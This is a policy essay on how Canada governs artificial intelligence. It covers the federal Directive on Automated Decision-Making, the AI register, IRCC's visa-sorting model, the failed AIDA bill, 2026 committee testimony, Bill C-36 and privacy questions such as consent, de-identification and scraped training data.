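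Ontario legislated instead. Bill 194, passed in November 2024, created the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, which can apply to provincial ministries, municipalities and school boards. The Act leaves most of the detailed AI rules to regulations. Patricia Kosseim, the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner, objected that the bill lacked binding principles for AI and independent oversight. A statute has more legal force than the Directive, but on Kosseim's account this one left the same enforcement gap.

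### What the AI register shows

In November 2025 the federal government published its first AI register, a public list of AI systems across government. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 organisations. They counted answers in the register's standard fields, such as developer and status, and coded the written descriptions for information about data, administrative procedures and the judgment left to officials.

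They classed 86 percent of the systems as internal tools for efficiency. About 21 percent used personal information, and 24 percent of entries did not specify what data the system used. About 44 percent of systems were in development and 39 percent in production. Departments had built 43 percent themselves and bought 38 percent from vendors; Microsoft supplied 46 systems. The entries often listed faster work as an expected benefit but rarely explained how staff learned to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes.

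The 86 percent figure could mislead, because "internal" systems can still affect the public. Employment and Social Development Canada, for example, has a system that highlights "essential details" for officers assessing whether an employer needs a foreign worker. Only officials use it, but their decision affects the employer and the worker. Under the Secretariat's guide, the Directive applies to software that summarises a file for an officer deciding eligibility.

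The register is also broader than the Directive in one respect, because it includes a fraud-detection system at the Canada Revenue Agency. An entry in the register does not show that anyone has assessed the system under the Directive.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register gives the public information but no way to contest it. That is a fair description of the entries, but the study can't show how officials use the systems. For example, a department may train its staff thoroughly without mentioning it in the register.

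### The visa model under the Directive

IRCC's model for sorting visitor visa applications shows in more detail how the Directive works in practice. Das and colleagues examined the model's algorithmic impact assessment and its peer review by the National Research Council, the government's research agency. The reviewers looked at how IRCC had built and tested the model, a decision tree that reaches its result through a series of simple splits in the data. They called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" but recommended trying more complex models. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

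That is a benefit of the process, since the department had to defend a technical choice to outside specialists and the public can read the exchange. But the reviewers mostly evaluated the modelling, not how officers decide the files they receive. The assessment also describes records of bias testing, audit trails and overrides, but repeatedly notes that many of these are not public, so applicants can learn that IRCC has a process for testing bias but cannot see the results.

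IRCC keeps the model's rules and analysis from officers so that they don't influence the officers' judgment. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes a full explanation harder to give. The officer who writes the refusal can explain why the applicant's finances were inadequate, but someone else at IRCC would have to explain why the model sent her file to him.

IRCC leaves every refusal to an officer, which is more than the Directive requires at level II. To automate refusals, IRCC would have to update the assessment, and the new answers might raise the impact level. If the level did not rise, the Directive's rules on human involvement would allow the change.

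To see how applicants understand the process, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums in September 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers read those in the three groups specifically about visitor visas, roughly 5 percent of the total. According to one post, a traveller's friend had been refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He had reported C$1,500 for his time in Canada, and the stated reason for the refusal was insufficient finances. Others tried to work out the criteria from one another's results, comparing waiting times or asking how much money to show in a bank account.

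In its assessment, IRCC rates the model as having "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, partly because the model cannot refuse anyone. The researchers argue that this rating overlooks how waiting and uncertainty harm people, such as a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth. Their evidence can't show that the model caused any of the delays or refusals, because people with problems are more likely to post and an officer with no software might have made the same decisions. To find out whether sorting makes some applicants wait longer, IRCC could publish processing times and refusal rates for each of the model's queues.

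## AI bills, privacy law and the data behind AI, 2022 to 2026

The Directive binds only federal departments. In June 2022 the government tried to regulate AI in the private sector too, with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), one of three statutes in Bill C-27. The other two would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules and set up a tribunal for privacy cases. Both had appeared in an earlier bill, C-11, which died before the 2021 election. AIDA was new, and Scassa writes in *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023) that it surprised many people. Six months earlier, the prime minister's written instructions to the responsible minister had mentioned AI only in connection with technical standards, research and innovation.

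### What AIDA would have done

AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems. A company that designed or supplied a system would first have to decide whether it was high-impact. If it was, the company would have to identify the risks of harm and biased output, reduce them, check that its measures worked and keep records. It would also have to publish a description of the system and tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

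Under AIDA, the minister could, for example, have demanded records from a Toronto company that sold résumé-screening software to employers across Canada, if he had reasonable grounds to think the software was biased. If he had grounds to think the company had broken the rules, he could have ordered an audit, though the company would have chosen and paid the auditor. He could then have ordered changes, or ordered the company to stop using the software if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The company might have faced a fine or prosecution. A rejected job applicant could not have filed a complaint under AIDA and would have had to rely on other laws, such as human rights legislation.

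AIDA would not have applied to federal government institutions. A department that wrote its own software would have had no duties under the bill, although a company supplying a department might have had some at the design stage. The bill also excluded every product, service and activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. Scassa objects that this would have exempted ordinary hiring software, which the Department of National Defence had already contracted for. She compares the exclusion with the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which exempted only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes.

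The constitution also limited the bill's scope. The federal government based AIDA on its power over international and interprovincial trade, so the bill would not have covered a company that did business in only one province.

The bill left most of the important details to regulations. The cabinet would later have defined "high-impact" and set the rules for assessing systems, reducing risks and anonymising data. It would also have decided which breaches could lead to a fine, how large the fine could be and how a company could appeal.

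### The argument about agility

The government justified this approach in the bill's preamble, which called for "an agile regulatory framework" that would help organisations comply and innovate. The cabinet can usually change a regulation faster than Parliament can amend a statute. This argument gained some support when generative AI reached the public in November 2022, five months after AIDA was introduced, because the bill did not adequately address it.

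Scassa replies that postponing the rules does not make them agile. Agile regulation needs a regulator that can try out a rule, measure the results and adjust the rule. One way to do this is a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision. AIDA had no independent regulator. The minister would have enforced the law and written some of its regulations, while his department also promoted the AI industry. He could have delegated enforcement to an AI and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would have been an official in the same department.

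She also warns that the regulations might never come. Canada's 2010 anti-spam law included a right to sue that depended on regulations, and 12 years later nobody had drafted them. At a Canadian Bar Association symposium, she compared AIDA's agility to the arc of a body falling off a cliff. "It's agile, but it's not my kind of agile," she said, according to CBA National's *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI*.

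The government had a good argument for keeping the list of high-impact systems flexible, but a much weaker one for leaving out the rules on fines and appeals, since a new kind of AI doesn't change whether a company should be able to appeal.

Scassa's other main objection is to AIDA's definition of harm, which covered only physical or psychological harm, property damage and economic loss to individuals. If the résumé software rejected too many applicants from one ethnic group, no single applicant might be able to prove that she was rejected because of bias, but the pattern could be obvious across thousands of applications. Scassa points out that the Directive's impact assessment already includes questions about effects on communities.

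The two sides also disagreed about consultation. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member of Parliament, said in October 2023 that AIDA had gone through more than 300 consultations, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #92 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Scassa had complained that the public had no say before the government introduced the bill. Turnbull did not say when the meetings took place or who attended, so his figure doesn't show that she was wrong. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry, told the same committee in February 2024 that the consultations had relied too heavily on industry. He cited Scassa's research and called for a restart, according to openparliament.ca.

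François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, had said that Canada could be the first country with a regulatory framework for AI. The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* reports that Scassa answered that there was "no prize" for being first. Her article recommended scrapping AIDA, consulting properly and giving more money and powers to existing regulators, including those for privacy, competition and human rights. Champagne proposed amendments that listed high-impact uses such as employment and biometric data, but Bill C-27 died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

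### What should replace it

In March 2026 the House of Commons industry committee began a new study of AI. Scassa testified on 9 March that the government seemed unlikely to revive AIDA (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). She cited a KPMG survey in which 92 percent of Canadians believed the country had no AI regulation. In her view, Canada has a considerable amount, but much of it is soft law and hard to find.

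Privacy law already applies to AI. Human rights commissions, financial regulators and law societies also issue guidance on it. The federal government has the Directive, a guide to generative AI for public servants and a list of suppliers that have committed to responsible AI principles. Amendments to the Red Tape Reduction Act would allow regulatory sandboxes across the federal sector. Companies also follow technical standards, and private bodies may certify the companies' compliance.

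Scassa told the committee that many of these measures are voluntary and lack oversight. Existing regulators may need new powers and more money to enforce rules on AI. She proposed a national body to coordinate the rules, work with the provinces and take up people's concerns about AI systems in business and government. This would also help small companies, which have trouble keeping track of so many separate rules. She also wanted a public plan showing which laws the government meant to change.

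Two of her academic colleagues disagreed about what Parliament should do next when they testified on 23 March. Michael Geist, who holds the University of Ottawa's research chair in internet and e-commerce law, wanted it to pass a modern privacy law first and then an AI transparency act. According to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026) for that meeting, his act would make AI companies publish their policies, including those on when they ban users or report them to police, disclose which works they used to train language models, and report government requests to remove content or target users. Geist thought AIDA had been a rushed copy of the European approach and that reviving it could hurt Canada's AI industry.

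Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, found it "very difficult to envisage a future for Canada without an overarching statutory framework". He wanted a ban on the most harmful systems, compulsory risk assessments for high-risk ones and remedies for people wronged by automated decisions. He thought the European Union's categories were about right.

They agreed that privacy reform was urgent. The difference between their proposals matters most to someone who has already lost a loan or a job. Geist's transparency act might help her learn how the company trained its model, but his description of it did not include a remedy for her. Bennett's statute would give her one, although he did not explain how to avoid the problem AIDA faced in setting detailed rules for a technology that keeps changing. Parliament could put the remedy into privacy law without waiting for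 a general AI statute, at least where a system uses personal information.

### Bill C-36

The government chose an order closer to Geist's. In its June 2026 national strategy, *AI for All*, it signalled that it would deal with AI risks through targeted measures, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). On 15 June Evan Solomon, the minister for AI and digital innovation, introduced Bill C-36, the third attempt since 2020 to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* reports that he presented privacy protection as a basis for AI innovation and public trust.

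The bill's Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act would recognise privacy as a fundamental right. The Centre for Digital Rights, which had consulted Scassa and Bennett, asked for this in its brief on Bill C-27. The new act would also regulate automated decision-making by businesses, though the bill contains no separate AI statute. It would create a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission instead of C-27's tribunal, and the commission would replace the Privacy Commissioner as the federal regulator for the private sector.

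According to Gowling WLG, the maximum penalty is $10 million or 3 percent of a company's gross global revenue, whichever is greater, rising to $25 million or 5 percent for certain offences. Under the lower scale, a company with $1 billion in revenue could face a penalty of up to $30 million. For companies with less than about $333 million in revenue, the maximum on that scale is $10 million, so a start-up with $5 million in revenue could in theory face a penalty of twice its revenue. The regulator would not have to impose the maximum, but small companies have some reason to worry about how it would use its discretion.

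The campaign group OpenMedia objects mainly to the regulator. Its *Fix Bill C-36* argues that the cabinet would appoint the commission, which would report to the same minister who is trying to attract AI investment. Scassa made a similar objection to AIDA's commissioner. A separate commission should have more independence than an official inside the minister's department, but the Privacy Commissioner already exists and doesn't report to the AI minister. The government would need a good reason to take this work away from him.

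Bill C-36 had not been debated at second reading by late July, according to Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). On 19 September it was still waiting for the autumn session, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026). Geist estimates that the bill, if passed, will not take effect until about 2030, as Parliament Audit reports in *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

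That timetable lends some support to Scassa's argument that policymakers lack urgency about updating privacy law for AI. She made the argument in a December 2026 podcast interview with Elizabeth Dubois, a communication scholar at the University of Ottawa, according to Dubois's summary from PolCommTech's *Privacy and AI with Teresa Scassa* (2026). Scassa had described many of the problems three years earlier, when she testified about the privacy half of Bill C-27.

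### Why consent and de-identification are failing

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Data Protection in Canada*, Scassa argues that PIPEDA's reliance on individual consent no longer seems adequate when connected devices continuously collect huge amounts of data and companies use it for AI. A shopper might agree to let a supermarket record her purchases. Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor who testified alongside Scassa in 2023, told the committee that a company could compare such a record with large statistical studies and infer something about the shopper's health. The shopper never gave the supermarket any health information, so it is hard to say she agreed to its use.

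Bill C-27 would have let a company use personal information without consent if it had a "legitimate interest" in doing so. The interest had to outweigh any harm to the person, a reasonable person had to expect the use, and the company could not use the information to influence the person's decisions. In her opening statement, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Scassa objected that the bill also kept "implied consent", so a company could avoid these conditions by claiming that a customer had silently agreed. She proposed removing implied consent from the bill.

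She also criticised a clause that let companies share de-identified data with governments, hospitals and universities for "socially beneficial purposes" without telling the people concerned. The clause came from Bill C-11, which defined "de-identified" to mean what is now called anonymised. Bill C-27 kept the wording of the clause but weakened the definition, making it easier for someone to work out whose data it was. Scassa supported sharing data for public purposes, but she wanted companies to notify the Privacy Commissioner, sign an agreement with the recipient and, ideally, notify the public.

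Bill C-27's privacy rules did not apply to anonymised data, so stronger anonymisation would not have solved everything. In the Hill Times article *Necessary but not enough*, Scassa (2023) called this exemption a "backdoor" out of privacy law. A company could anonymise its customers' records and use them to build a system that affected those same customers. AIDA had some rules for anonymised data, but they covered only the companies within its limited scope.

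### Scraped data and the OpenAI case

An AI company can also collect personal information from websites without dealing with the people the information describes. If a woman writes about her diabetes on a public forum, a company can copy her post along with millions of others and use them to train a language model. PIPEDA allows the use of publicly available information without consent, but only the kinds that the regulations list. The Privacy Commissioner holds that social media posts don't qualify.

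Scassa told the committee in 2023 that this protection was too fragile. The cabinet could change the regulations, and C-27's proposed tribunal could have rejected the Commissioner's interpretation. She wanted the statute itself to bar companies from harvesting personal data from the internet except in limited circumstances. Her example was Clearview AI, which copied photographs from websites and turned them into a facial recognition database. She said a picture of someone receiving an award at a public event can quickly become sensitive biometric data.

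Bennett testified in March 2026 that the Privacy Commissioner was investigating OpenAI's use of Canadians' personal data without consent to train the models behind ChatGPT. The privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have since issued a joint report on OpenAI's violation of existing Canadian privacy laws. PolCommTech lists the report alongside the Scassa interview.

The case supports Scassa's point that Canada already regulates AI in some ways, since the commissioners did not need AIDA to investigate. It also shows how late privacy law can take effect, because their report came more than three years after ChatGPT's launch. Removing the woman's name from her forum post might not have protected her. Krishnamurthy warned in 2023 that AI systems can retain their training data and that a determined user may be able to extract it. Bennett also pointed out that chatbots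 regularly give false information about people, who cannot correct it.

### Communities and data sovereignty

According to Dubois, Scassa explained in the December interview that AI can harm minority communities both when they are missing from the data and when they have no say in how the data is used. These problems call for different remedies. If a medical system has learned from very few patients in a community, it may make more mistakes about them, so its developers need more data. But the community might reasonably refuse to provide it if an insurer could later use the same records to raise everyone's premiums. Individual consent doesn't solve this, because a patient who agrees to share her records can help a company draw conclusions about her neighbours.

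This is one reason for Scassa's interest in data sovereignty, the ability of a country or community to decide how data about it is governed. Canadian politicians often discuss it as a question of where servers are located. James Elder, a computer vision researcher at York University who testified with Scassa in March, wanted secure storage in Canada to keep Canadian data and intellectual property in the country. Geist disagreed with this emphasis, saying that putting the servers in Gatineau, across the river from Parliament, would make no difference if Canadian privacy law did not apply to the data.

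Geist is right that the data's location isn't enough, and Canadian law may not be enough for a minority community either. A company could store the patients' records in Gatineau and follow every federal rule without asking the community what it wanted. The community would need some power over how others use the data, which neither local storage nor a national privacy statute automatically provides.

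### The cost of stricter rules

The best argument against broad rules is that they can stop useful work without protecting anyone. Julien Billot, who runs the federally funded organisation Scale AI, told the committee in March about an aircraft de-icing company that uses AI to spray less glycol. Another project helps cities predict where potholes will appear. He said about 90 percent of Scale AI's projects use fairly traditional methods and raise no privacy issues. Elder warned of the "risk of missing out" if Canada avoids AI.

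Large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. At the Bill C-27 hearings, recorded on openparliament.ca, a technology industry witness called compliance costs "incredibly high" but said the companies on the panel had the money to meet them. The witness expected serious damage to Canada's own AI industry and urged Parliament not to go beyond European standards. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Getting Personal* reports criticism that PIPEDA's consent rules burden individuals too much and restrict business too tightly.

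Requiring consent can also make an AI system worse. If a company developing medical imaging software had to get new consent from every patient, the patients who agreed might differ from those who didn't, and some communities might be missing from the data.

These are good arguments against regulating every algorithm or requiring consent for every use, but they are less persuasive against Scassa's proposals. Privacy law doesn't apply to glycol measurements, and AIDA's main duties covered only high-impact systems. In 2023 she accepted that companies could use some data without consent if they met strict conditions. She told the committee in March that clear rules can help companies know how to act, but that "there are some innovations we really need to get in the way of". Billot himself wanted a regulatory framework, because company directors need to trust the systems they buy.

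### Stricter duties for business than for government

If Bill C-36 passes, a bank that uses software to refuse a loan will have statutory duties for automated decisions and could face large penalties. A federal department that uses similar software to refuse a benefit will still answer only to the Treasury Board, under the Directive. Proposals in the Privacy Act review for rights to an explanation and a human review would narrow this difference, but the Privacy Commissioner still could not order a department to fix a problem.

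Scassa accepts that government and business may need different privacy rules. But in her article on AIDA, she points out that the European Union covers both with one main data protection law, and that Quebec reformed its two laws together in 2021 so that they would share definitions and approaches. The federal government is reforming its laws separately. Bill C-36 would also divide oversight, with the new commission supervising businesses while the Privacy Commissioner continued to supervise government departments.

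This gets the priorities backwards. Someone who needs a federal disability benefit can't apply to another government the way she could try another bank after being refused a loan.
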